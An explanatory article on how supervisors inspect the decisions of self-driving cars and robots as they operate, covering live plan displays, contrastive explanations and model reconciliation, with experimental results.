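# How human supervisors inspect the decisions of autonomous vehicles and robots while they operate

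## Why supervisors need to see how an agent decides

Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots choose many of their own actions, and people still watch over many of these machines. In this field, an *agent* is a vehicle or robot, including its hardware and software, that chooses its own actions. Its *supervisor* is a person who watches it at work and can intervene. Supervisors already see what the agent does, and inspection during operation also lets them see how it makes its decisions.

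*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a car on a private test track that reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The person at the wheel reasonably assumed that the cone was the cause, but there were other possible explanations. The software might have detected something that was not there. It might have read the scene correctly but chosen a poor response. Or a separate safety rule might have overridden a plan to drive on and applied the brakes. A supervisor in the driver's seat cannot tell these explanations apart by watching the car, because in each case it stops beside the cone.

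The driver needs to know what caused the stop, because each cause predicts different behaviour. If the cone caused it, the car will stop at other cones and nowhere else. If the software registers objects that do not exist, the car may brake on an empty road. If a safety rule triggered the braking, the planned path was dangerous, and the driver has been relying on the last safeguard without knowing it. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, so the guess about the cone was wrong.

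### From sensors to movement

In most self-driving cars, a perception module turns raw sensor data into a description of which objects are around the car and where they are. A planner uses that description to choose a *trajectory*, a path with its timing, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. The planner in the car that Kenny and colleagues studied scores 146 candidate trajectories by how closely each resembles what a human driver would do, then selects the one with the highest score. It repeats this process as the car moves.

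The planner is the car's *decision model*, the part of an agent that chooses an action based on its picture of the situation. A simple mobile robot may instead use a hand-written plan that, for example, sends it back to the charger when its battery is low. A car often also has a *backup safety system*, a separate set of rules that can override the planner, for example by braking when a collision is imminent.

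A fault can occur at any link, and good behaviour can hide it. On the same test track, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time because the backup system intervened. Perception had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to take cyclists as input, and it chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. A supervisor who judged by behaviour alone would have wrongly concluded that the planner could avoid cyclists.

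Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, point out that as robots' reasoning grows more complex, even their designers find it hard to identify faults from observable behaviour. One way to identify a fault is a *counterfactual test*, which involves changing one suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour changes, as the team did with the cone. This takes a few minutes on a closed track but is rarely possible in traffic.

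### Who supervises, and with how much time

The *safety driver* sits at the wheel of a vehicle under development. In the tests with the cone, this person drove by hand between runs, switched on the self-driving mode, monitored the car and took over if it drove unsafely. An engineer and a researcher were also present. The safety driver has to take over within a second or two. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, measured from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. Between runs, the safety driver has more time to think, ask the engineer and try the same stretch again.

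The driver of a partly automated car has the same controls but none of that support. At this level of automation (Level 2 on the scale set by SAE, an engineering standards body), the car steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible for monitoring the road. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print gives this responsibility to all drivers, including the 93-year-old in its advertisement. The hard cases are those in which the car misses a hazard, or plans a path straight through it, and issues no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) call these silent failures in *From Awareness to Intent*. In three of their simulator scenarios, the only early clue was an object that might hide someone, such as a parked car or an advertising board, visible from 50 to 70 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in about 3.6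 to 5 seconds.

Drivers in the published studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed took 2.72 seconds on average to take over. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and there was a long tail of slow responders. These times are measured from an alarm. Without one, an average driver in the simulator's situation would have perhaps one or two seconds to notice a problem, and a slow driver would have no time to spare. The comparison is rough because it mixes different experiments, but it suggests that a driver can read very little off a screen at such a moment, so the display has to help mostly beforehand.

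A *remote assistant* works at a desk and helps driverless vehicles that get stuck or meet something ambiguous. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They do not monitor the cars continuously, but answer requests from the cars' software. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey gives the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds", during which the software keeps driving. Assistants are not responsible for avoiding collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reports that when a Waymo car braked and struck a student on foot, the assistant acted only afterwards, by calling 911 and directing the car to the kerb.

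Companies differ in what they allow assistants to do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets them give only information and advice. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, has them approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another path. Tesla lets them drive the car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Even advice alone can determine what a car does. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted an assistant to report whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

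An operator who divides attention evenly among ten robots can watch each one for only six seconds a minute. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) suggest that an operator of several robots could start from an overview that shows the whole group as one entity, with averages, and open a single robot's goals, sensor readings and progress when needed. However, an average over ten robots can look normal while one of them is in trouble.

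### What the supervisor knows and what the agent provides

A *mental model* is a person's working beliefs about how the agent decides, used to explain and predict its behaviour. "It stops for cones" is a simple mental model. It explained the stop on the test track but led to the wrong prediction that the car would drive on once the cone was gone.

*Situation awareness* concerns the present moment. Wang and colleagues use the standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For someone supervising the car at the cone, perceiving would mean noticing that the software has registered a stopped vehicle ahead. Comprehending would mean understanding that the car is braking for it, and projecting would mean expecting another stop at the same spot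 on the next lap. Situation awareness and mental models depend on each other, since a driver with a wrong mental model can perceive everything on the display and still project the wrong outcome.

An agent's *transparency* is how far it makes its goals, reasoning and expected outcomes available to the supervisor. The test car's dashboard had a map of the detected objects and the chosen trajectory, which showed the car's inputs and intentions but not the reason for its choice. To show the reason, the researchers added a row of percentages for named situations.

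Each such situation is a *concept*, a type of situation that a person can name and to which a network assigns a probability. The probability of one concept, "approaching stopped vehicle", peaked shortly before the car halted at the cone. How useful these probabilities are as explanations depends on where in the planner they come from. In the main version of the system that Kenny and colleagues built, they are the only input to the step that scores the trajectories. They therefore help produce the decision, which makes them a *causally faithful explanation* of it. Such an explanation can still describe the road wrongly. There was no stopped vehicle near the cone, but the high probability explained the braking because the planner was acting on that error.

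A *post hoc explanation* is produced alongside or after a decision and plays no part in making it. The same team also built a post hoc version of their system, with the concept readings running parallel to the scoring step, and used it when the car kept stopping near some parked vehicles. The reading for "Close to another vehicle" was high, but it had no effect on the scores, so it could only suggest a cause. The driver then placed the car farther from the parked vehicles and it set off again, which supported the suggestion. Post hoc explanations are simpler to add to an existing planner and may well be right, but the way they are built does not guarantee it.

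### Before release, during operation, after an accident

Other groups besides supervisors want to know how an agent decides. *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE that defines transparency separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5.

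Certifiers judge a whole design before release. They need evidence of how the maker checked the system, which at the higher levels includes source code and the materials to repeat the tests. Investigators work backwards from a single event. The draft's levels for them start with a device that records the robot's surroundings and go up to a log of the reasons for its high-level decisions. Investigators may need to establish something as basic as who was in control, as in the crash Campbell (2026) covers in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. For users, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?".

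The ratings are independent of each other. A vehicle could log a reason for every decision and rate well for investigators while showing its driver nothing. The purpose of a drive also doesn't determine which kind of inspection takes place. The runs past the cone were development tests, but the driver read the explanations during them and changed what happened next. Inspection during operation differs from the other two kinds because the person can still act on the information, usually with far less time to study it.

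### Three meanings of transparency

People who call for transparent robots have not always wanted the same thing. Theodorou and colleagues found three different mechanisms under the one word.

Some researchers mean that the system should report its reliability, that is, how prone it is to error in the current conditions. They cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who received extra feedback about a system's failures learned when they could rely on it. Trust that matches the agent's reliability in this way is called *calibrated trust*. At the cone, the driver would have known from a poor reliability figure to be ready, but not what to be ready for.

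Others mean that the robot should report unexpected behaviour. Kim and Hinds (2006) used a robot that alerted its user when it detected its own abnormal behaviour. Theodorou and colleagues object that nothing guarantees a robot will detect its own misbehaviour, so the alert may just add a second black box to the first. They do not dismiss the idea, because detecting that something is wrong is often easier than finding out why. A robot that keeps a model of its surroundings can flag a sensor reading as improbable without identifying the cause.

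The later evidence mostly favours the objection. At the cone, the planner classified the scene as one with a stopped vehicle and chose to stop, as it should for a stopped vehicle. A check on whether the action suited that classification would have found no error. Silent failures on the road have the same form. Remote assistance has a similar weakness, at least where assistants wait for the vehicle to request help, because a confident misreading of the scene would not trigger a request.

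Theodorou and colleagues propose defining transparency as exposing the robot's decision making at all times, not only when something goes wrong. The user should be able to request an accurate account of the robot's capabilities, its goals and progress towards them, its sensory inputs, its reliability, and any unexpected events. This definition includes the other two meanings and makes the person, rather than the robot, responsible for noticing trouble, which the person can do by comparing the robot's picture of the scene with the scene itself.

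Following an agent's decisions takes up the supervisor's attention. A robot running a simple reactive plan may call the plan's elements thousands of times a minute, and it can make decisions faster than a person can tell them apart. Any display must therefore leave most of them out, and somebody has to choose which. Theodorou and colleagues thought that a moving picture of the plan would be easy to follow even for less technical users, but said that their beliefs about transparency still needed testing.

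## Live displays of a robot's plan

A live display of a robot's plan requires a plan that can be drawn. Some robots have one because programmers wrote their decision model as an explicit program with named goals, conditions and actions. If the display accurately reports the parts of the program that selected an action, it explains the action by showing what actually caused it.

### How a reactive plan chooses

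A *reactive plan* is a set of goals and ready-made responses that a robot checks against its sensor readings several times a second. *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) describes a planner that runs such plans on a hobbyist's circuit board with 8 kilobytes of working memory.

The top level of an Instinct plan consists of the robot's *drives*. Each drive is a goal with a priority and a *releaser*, a condition that must hold before the drive can take control. In every cycle, the planner gives control to the highest-priority drive whose releaser holds, even if this interrupts another drive. Each drive has a subplan of smaller steps below it, ending in physical actions such as turning or stopping. An action that takes time returns the status "in progress", and the planner can meanwhile check for anything more urgent.

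A robot's priorities can change while it operates. A drive to recharge the battery might have medium priority at half charge and top priority at 10%. The same robot in the same spot may therefore act differently an hour later, and an onlooker cannot see why.

The planner's developers used it in R5, a small tracked robot that searches an enclosed space for people. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list its six drives from highest to lowest priority:

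| Drive | Releaser | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is near an obstacle and is not busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed time to save the battery |
| Protect Motors | The motor current reaches a threshold | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving, but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | It has travelled some way since the last confirmed human, is near an obstacle and senses heat | Moves and shows coloured lights to get the person to move |
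| Emergency Avoid | Its corner sensors pick up infrared light reflected by something close | Reverses a little and turns by a fixed angle |
| Roam | It is not sleeping | Drives around and steers away from obstacles ahead |

Sleep is first in the list because its priority climbs steadily until the robot has slept. Just after a rest, it is very low.

Suppose R5 is crossing its pen towards a bucket that stands slightly to one side, where the scanning head has missed it. The robot slept recently, so Sleep has a low priority. The motors draw a normal current, the head is scanning, there is no heat source in front, and the corner sensors pick up no reflection. That leaves Roam in control, and the robot drives on.

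Then infrared light bounces off the bucket into a corner sensor. The planner usually ran at eight cycles a second in the team's experiments, so within about an eighth of a second it detects that the releaser of Emergency Avoid holds. Roam's releaser also still holds, because the robot is awake, but Emergency Avoid has higher priority and interrupts Roam. The robot reverses and turns towards whichever side appears less blocked. The planner has stored the point Roam had reached in its subplan. When Emergency Avoid no longer needs control, the planner checks that the conditions for Roam's next step still hold and continues from there.

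Someone outside the pen sees a robot approach a bucket, back off and leave. That person could easily conclude that the robot had come to inspect the bucket.

### From the plan to the screen

Instinct reports what happens to each element of the plan through six *callbacks*, short functions that the planner runs when certain events occur. Five report whether an element is executing, has succeeded, has failed, has met an error or is still in progress. The sixth reports the element's sensor readings. R5 sends these reports as text over Wi-Fi to a server, which replaces the elements' numbers with their names and keeps a log.

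Reporting slows the robot's planner. The planner can sustain 20 cycles a second when every element reports every event, and it can reach 40 with less reporting. Both rates are well above the eight cycles a second that the experiments needed.

A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and reads the reports, either live or from the log alongside a video. According to Theodorou and colleagues, an element flashes when the planner calls it, glows according to how often this happens, and dims over an interval the user sets. At the bucket, Emergency Avoid would light up while Roam began to fade. The slow fading helps a person who looks up a moment late. Users can also hide the lower branches of the tree.

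A lit element shows which part of the program has control, but its name can mislead. "Detect Human" lights up when R5 senses heat under the right conditions, and that heat can come from an animal. The viewer would then wrongly believe a person was there, even though the display correctly showed what the robot was doing. Similarly, the planner at the traffic cone acted on a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

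R5 sometimes hit an obstacle that it should have avoided, and its developers, Wortham and colleagues, could not easily reproduce the fault. They watched the robot and the live trace together during a failure and quickly found that two of the drives were interacting badly. But they had designed the plan themselves and knew what each element was supposed to do.

### Two experiments with lay observers

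Wortham and colleagues ran one experiment online and another in a science centre to find out whether people without that knowledge would also benefit. In both, they compared people who only watched R5 with people who also saw the ABOD3 tree. The tree showed little more than the six drives, and the team did not explain it.

In the online experiment, the team divided 45 people into two groups with similar numbers of programmers and a similar mix of men and women. Both groups watched a video of about five minutes in which R5 moved around a pen and a researcher interacted with it. One group's video also showed the tree, with its drives lighting up in time with the robot's movements. Afterwards, the participants described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing.

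One researcher marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy without knowing which group the participant belonged to. The team then discarded the question about stopping because participants took it to include the robot's short pauses for scanning, when it was meant to cover only the long pauses in which the robot slept. The remaining three questions gave a maximum score of 6.

The second experiment ran for three days at the At-Bristol science centre, where 55 adult visitors sat beside the pen and watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front showed the tree during some periods and was off during others. The questionnaire was the same, except that the question about stopping mentioned the robot's lights going out.

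| Result | Online, without display (22 people) | Online, with display (23) | In person, without display (28) | In person, with display (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy score, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean intelligence rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

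Accuracy rose by about a point and a half both online, where people watched a video, and in person, where they watched a live robot. Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0065 online and p = 0.0013 in person), and the similar gains in both settings make the result more convincing. Scores also varied more among people who had the display, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points compared with 1.4 for those without it, apparently because some viewers learned a good deal from the tree and others very little.

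People's confidence did not match their accuracy. Two thirds of the online viewers without the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, although their group earned less than a third of the available points. The display affected confidence little online but much more in person.

The evidence that the display led people to describe the robot as thinking is weaker. Online, 15 of 23 people with the display said that the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of 22 without it, a difference at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050). In person, the difference was not significant (p = 0.50). The team had expected that seeing how the robot worked would make people less inclined to use words like "thinking". They suggest that people regard navigation as easy and were surprised by how many steps it took the robot. Ratings of intelligence did not change significantly in either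 experiment.

The visitors at the science centre also chose words to describe how they felt. With the display on, 12 chose "happy" and 10 chose "excited", compared with 5 for each word when it was off. The overall difference in reported emotion was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

### How much the observers missed

Viewers who had the display still scored little more than half the marks on average. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier account of the online experiment, quotes several wrong descriptions from people who had seen the tree and had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One thought the robot was making a 3D map and might then throw something into the bucket. Another believed it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. R5 had no drive for any of these things, and the screen showed the names of its six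 actual drives.

Viewers could miss a label even when it was lit. The Sleep drive lit up on the display each time the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one of the 23 online viewers who had the display gave sleep as the reason for stopping. This was partly because the question was ambiguous. Six people answered correctly in person, where the wording was clearer.

The display may also have helped simply by giving viewers labels to read. A viewer who saw "Detect Human" on the screen could work out most of the robot's task without following how it switched between drives. The questionnaire collected descriptions, so its results could not distinguish people who had read the labels from people who could predict what the robot would do next. The marker might also have guessed which group an answer came from if it used the display's labels.

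One person marked all the answers, so it is unclear how far the scores depended on that person's judgement. In the science centre, a visitor's group depended on whether the monitor happened to be on. The visitors who saw the display were younger on average (40 against 48), and 9 of them had scientific or technical degrees, compared with 5 in the other group. These differences could explain some of the gap in the in-person scores, but hardly the similar gain online, where the team had matched the groups in advance. The published in-person scores are out of 6, although the analysis included the reworded fourth question, which would raise the maximum to 8. The two groups can still be compared, but comparing their absolute scores with those from the video is less reliable.

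The larger gap between this study and real supervision is the observers' task. R5 had six drives and moved slowly around a pen, and the observers only watched it. They did not have to notice a fault, explain it or decide whether to intervene. The collision that the developers diagnosed shows that the same data can help people explain a fault, but the developers already knew the plan and could not compare how quickly they would have found the fault without the data.

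Wortham later tested larger and more international groups through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Wortham reports in *Using Other Minds* that the displays again improved understanding significantly, but accuracy did not exceed 59% in any experiment. A simple bee-like cover on the robot also made people's descriptions more accurate, perhaps because it drew their eyes to the robot. But it also drew attention away from the display, which then helped less.

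### Speech and augmented reality

A robot can also report its decisions aloud to people who cannot look at a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot speak as it selected its behaviours. In their initial experiments, this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual tree did and had no significant effect on their emotional response. But speech is slow, so the designer has to leave out even more of the plan's activity than on a screen.

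Speech also made people who watched a robot on video much more confident that they understood its behaviour. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. The extra confidence is useful to a supervisor only if their understanding also becomes more accurate.

ABOD3 normally needs a computer and a monitor beside the robot. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues moved it to a phone in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019). The user points the camera at R5 and marks the robot with a rectangle. The app tracks the robot across the picture and draws the drives next to it, in order of priority. Tapping a drive opens its subplan and hides the other drives, because the phone's screen is too small for the whole tree.

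The team tested the app in a study of 45 people, 22 of whom used it. On five-point scales, the users rated the robot as more alive than the other participants did (3.27 against 2.39), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). They were also more likely to say they would trust such a robot at home. The difference in friendliness is the least certain, because it only just reached significance and the team compared eleven ratings.

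Rotsidis and colleagues think the robot seemed livelier because the app showed it making choices even while it stood still. The app did not lead people to treat the robot as a person. Several participants called it "he", all of them in the group without the app. About half of each group said the robot was thinking, so the effect from the first online experiment was not replicated.

The main hypothesis was that the app would give people more accurate mental models. The evidence for this is thin, because the paper includes a random selection of written answers but no accuracy scores. One user of the app correctly wrote that R5 was exploring and trying to detect humans. Another wrote that it was "occasionally taking pictures", the same mistake someone without the app made.

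### Behaviour trees in current robots

Robot developers now more often write such programs as *behaviour trees*. Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* that these and the older state machines are the most widely used ways to model a robot's behaviour. A signal called a *tick* travels down from the root of the tree at a fixed frequency, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or running. A *sequence* node succeeds only if all its branches succeed, while a *selector* node needs just one to succeed.

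In one example of a behaviour tree, a robot carries objects between stations. A selector at the top of the tree checks the battery first. If the charge falls below 30%, the robot stops work, drives to the charger and later resumes where it stopped. The battery branch takes precedence because of its position in the tree, while Instinct sets precedence through a drive's priority. Behaviour trees make it easier to list several ways of reaching a goal and try them in turn, a feature that Instinct's developers borrowed.

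Every node in a behaviour tree returns a status, so a program can colour each node by its status while the robot runs. Groot, the graphical tool for one of the two most popular behaviour-tree libraries, can monitor a running tree in this way. The viewer for the other library has had little maintenance. Control nodes also work differently from one library to another, so identical drawings can represent different behaviour.

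Ghzouli and colleagues spent three months introducing behaviour trees to a team at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The team's previous software once had a graphical display, but the display became obsolete as the software changed. A safety expert there had trouble following why the software chose a sequence of actions, which made it harder to assess risks. She hoped that a tree would let operators see which parts of a mission were active, but worried that a large mission would be hard to display.

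Practitioners reported that trees made the robot's decision logic clearer and helped them talk to nontechnical colleagues. These are opinions from people who build or study robots, so they are weaker evidence about supervisors than the scores from the R5 experiments.

Engineers can also draw a tree's behaviour before the robot moves. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a tool that checks a behaviour tree against a formal specification. If the tree can violate the specification, the tool produces a sequence of ticks that leads to the violation and draws a picture of each one. An engineer can study the pictures for as long as necessary, but they come from a model of the robot and its surroundings, so they cannot show that a sensor has just detected a bucket.

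*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes a system in which operators can edit the behaviour tree while it runs. A pointer to the next action and a preview mode let the operator see what the robot is about to do, which R5's display did not. Such a view is easiest to provide when the actions follow a mostly fixed order, as when a robot opens a door and walks through. R5's next drive, by contrast, depended on sensor readings that had not arrived yet.

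## Asking an agent why it acted

A live plan display shows everything the plan is doing, and the viewer has to pick out what matters. If the viewer asks about one action, software can make that selection. It can answer "Why did you do that?" with the goals and conditions behind the action. For "Why didn't you do the other thing?", it only has to give the differences that led the agent to choose the action over that alternative. Software can compute both answers when the agent's decision model is an explicit program that the software can search.

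### From a decision to an explanation

Much of this work uses *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, which store three kinds of data. Beliefs are statements about the current situation, desires are goals, and intentions are the plans the agent has committed to. A programmer writes a library of plans and gives each one a condition for its use. When the agent takes on a goal, it selects a plan whose condition matches its beliefs, and the steps of that plan may be goals with plans of their own. People explain each other's actions in similar terms, so the stored data are easy to turn into an explanation of why the agent acted.

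*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has better free coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only if she is in. A shop sells good coffee, for which the agent needs money. These options form a tree. "Get coffee" branches into the three sources, and "get kitchen coffee" has three steps: get a staff card, go to the kitchen and get the coffee. The first step branches again, because the agent can use its own card or a colleague's.

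Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone asks why it took its own card.

The explanation software starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting three kinds of factor. It collects the goals above the action, but skips those that merely offer a choice, because "get coffee" is less informative than "get kitchen coffee". It collects beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. Where an alternative was available and the agent passed it over, the software adds a preference. The full explanation has six factors:

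| Factor | Why the full explanation includes it | Kept when the question is "why not a colleague's card?" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: get kitchen coffee | The card serves this goal | No |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Kitchen coffee requires one | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | This ruled out office coffee | No |
| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | The agent had money for the shop | No |
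| Belief: the agent has its own card | The action requires it | Yes |
| Preference: its own card over a colleague's | The colleague's card was available | Yes |

A *contrastive explanation* keeps only the factors that separate the chosen action from the *foil*, the alternative named in the question. The software finds the lowest point in the tree from which the agent could have reached either action. In this example, that point is the goal of getting a staff card. Everything above it applies to both cards, so the software discards it. The remaining explanation is that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. The software also drops the conditions for any earlier actions, on the assumption that people ask about the first action that surprised them.

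How much the rules shorten the explanation depends on the foil, the alternative the person asks about. If the person asks why the agent took its card instead of going to the shop, the two courses of action separate at the top of the tree, and the same rules keep all six factors. If the person names no foil, the software checks every possible one and keeps each factor that matters for at least one of them, so in this example asking only "why?" also produces the full list.

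Contrastive explanations can leave out more when the tree is larger. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same as the full ones grew.

### Do people prefer the shorter answer?

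Winikoff then tested the explanations on adults recruited online. All of them read about three actions of a pancake-making robot and three of a search-and-rescue drone. One group also read full explanations of the actions, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. Software produced the content of the explanations from a tree, and a person put it into English. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 of the 161 respondents, excluding 30 who failed at least one attention check and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about their trust.

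At the end, everyone saw both versions of each explanation and said which they preferred:

| What the robot or drone did | Contrastive explanation, in short | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
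| Flew towards a charging station with a low battery | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a first responder | It is with the responder and holds the undelivered supplies | No clear preference |
| Flew towards the depot to fetch supplies | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No clear preference |

The two cases in which people preferred the full version show how a contrastive explanation can go wrong. For the pancake, the software's foil was tossing it in the air, so the answer left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that readers had not considered tossing it. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so a reader would probably wonder why it was leaving. But the software explained why it was flying to the charger rather than already charging, and omitted the low battery. A short explanation is useless if it answers the wrong question,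 and Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). People who read no explanation fell in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either group. The groups rated the explanations' quality and level of detail similarly. People rated their own understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041), which could easily be chance with that many comparisons.

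In two scenarios, the spatula and the charging station, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read only what it did. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put readers off. Another possible reason is that a robot's use of a spatula it already has needs no explanation.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found support for that second reason. They described a kitchen robot's unexpected actions to 33 people from universities and research institutes. Each additional point of surprise, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3. When participants rated how useful different kinds of explanation were, the circumstances that had decided the action scored 4.38 out of 5, a long list of the robot's beliefs 3.88,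 and its general goal only 1.59. Winikoff's full explanations contained several such goals, including "I want to make pancakes".

Neither study shows that explanations help anyone supervise a robot. All the actions in Winikoff's scenarios were sensible, so more trust was appropriate there, but the results don't show whether explanations would also have increased readers' trust in a faulty machine. Nobody had to predict what the robot would do next. The full explanations may also have been at a disadvantage because, in both supply scenarios, they described the drone's task as guiding the responder when it was delivering supplies.

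### Correcting the supervisor's picture of the task

A contrastive explanation can still fail if the supervisor and the agent have different models of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that an explanation should address this difference. In *model reconciliation*, software compares the agent's model with the supervisor's and looks for the smallest correction to the supervisor's model that makes the agent's plan the best available.

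One example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which may topple if it drives with its arm stretched out and its torso raised. To carry a block to another place, Fetch picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who doesn't know about the risk would expect only three steps and see the tucking as a waste of time.

A planning model contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. Let R be the robot's model, H the person's model and π the robot's plan. C(π, R) is the cost of the plan according to R, and best(R) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal according to R. A plan that does not work in a model has infinite cost there. The need for an explanation arises when

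- C(π, R) = best(R), so the plan is optimal in the robot's model, but
- C(π, H) > best(H), so it is not optimal in the person's.

An explanation is a set of changes to H, each bringing it closer to R, that produces an updated model, H′. The explanation is *complete* if C(π, H′) = best(H′), and *minimally complete* if no smaller set of changes achieves this.

If all actions count equally, Fetch's four-action plan looks wasteful to the person, whose model allows a plan with three. Adding to that model the fact that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to fix this. The three-action plan then no longer works, and the robot's plan becomes the shortest.

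The person still does not know that driving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers it. If the person later learns only the requirement, the robot's plan will again look wrong, because it has no separate step for lowering the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if nothing the person later learns about the robot's model can undo it in this way. A monotonic explanation here must tell the person both that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The person can then learn that driving requires a lowered torso without being confused by the plan.

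The software finds the smallest correction by starting from the person's model and trying changes, one at a time and in combination, until the robot's plan is optimal in the changed model. It must recompute the optimal plan for each model it tries. This becomes a serious problem for vehicles, which combine continuous movement with discrete choices. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

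According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), there can be several smallest corrections to the person's model, and users valued some more than others although they were equivalent in theory. The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the software and, less realistically, that the robot has a copy of the person's model.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the user's question as a constraint on the planning problem. If a user asks why the robot Fetch does not drive straight off, the planner looks for a plan in which Fetch doesn't tuck its arm first. It finds none, which shows the user that the tucking step is necessary. Because the user supplies the alternative, the planner does not need a separate record of everything the user believes.

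### When the agent is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation moves the person's model towards the agent's, even if the agent's is false. At the traffic cone, the smallest correction would have been the false statement "there is a stopped vehicle ahead". A supervisor who can see the road can reject this correction and learn what the agent got wrong, but one who cannot see it may accept the error.

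Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, therefore let the correction run in both directions. Their robot is a wheelchair with an arm, built for people with severe motor impairments. A user can ask, for example, why it cannot grasp the "greenish cup". A language model matches the user's words to the robot's records and checks whether the robot

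- knows this kind of object,
- can in fact already perform the action,
- has located the object in the room, and
- is missing some condition for the action, or was never trained to perform it.

The reason comes from the robot's records, and the language model puts it into words. If the robot reports that a microwave is closed, the user can object that it is open, and the software changes the record. This method does not need a stored model of the user, because the question shows what the user expects.

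In tests on a digital copy of the robot, the system correctly explained every case in which the robot failed to find an object. It was right about missing conditions 79% of the time. Many of the errors came from unusual names, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name under which the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet. The language model sometimes took it for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the figure to 92%. The team has not yet tested the system with users. Letting users overwrite the robot's records creates a new risk, because the user may be wrong.

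### Questions to an underwater vehicle

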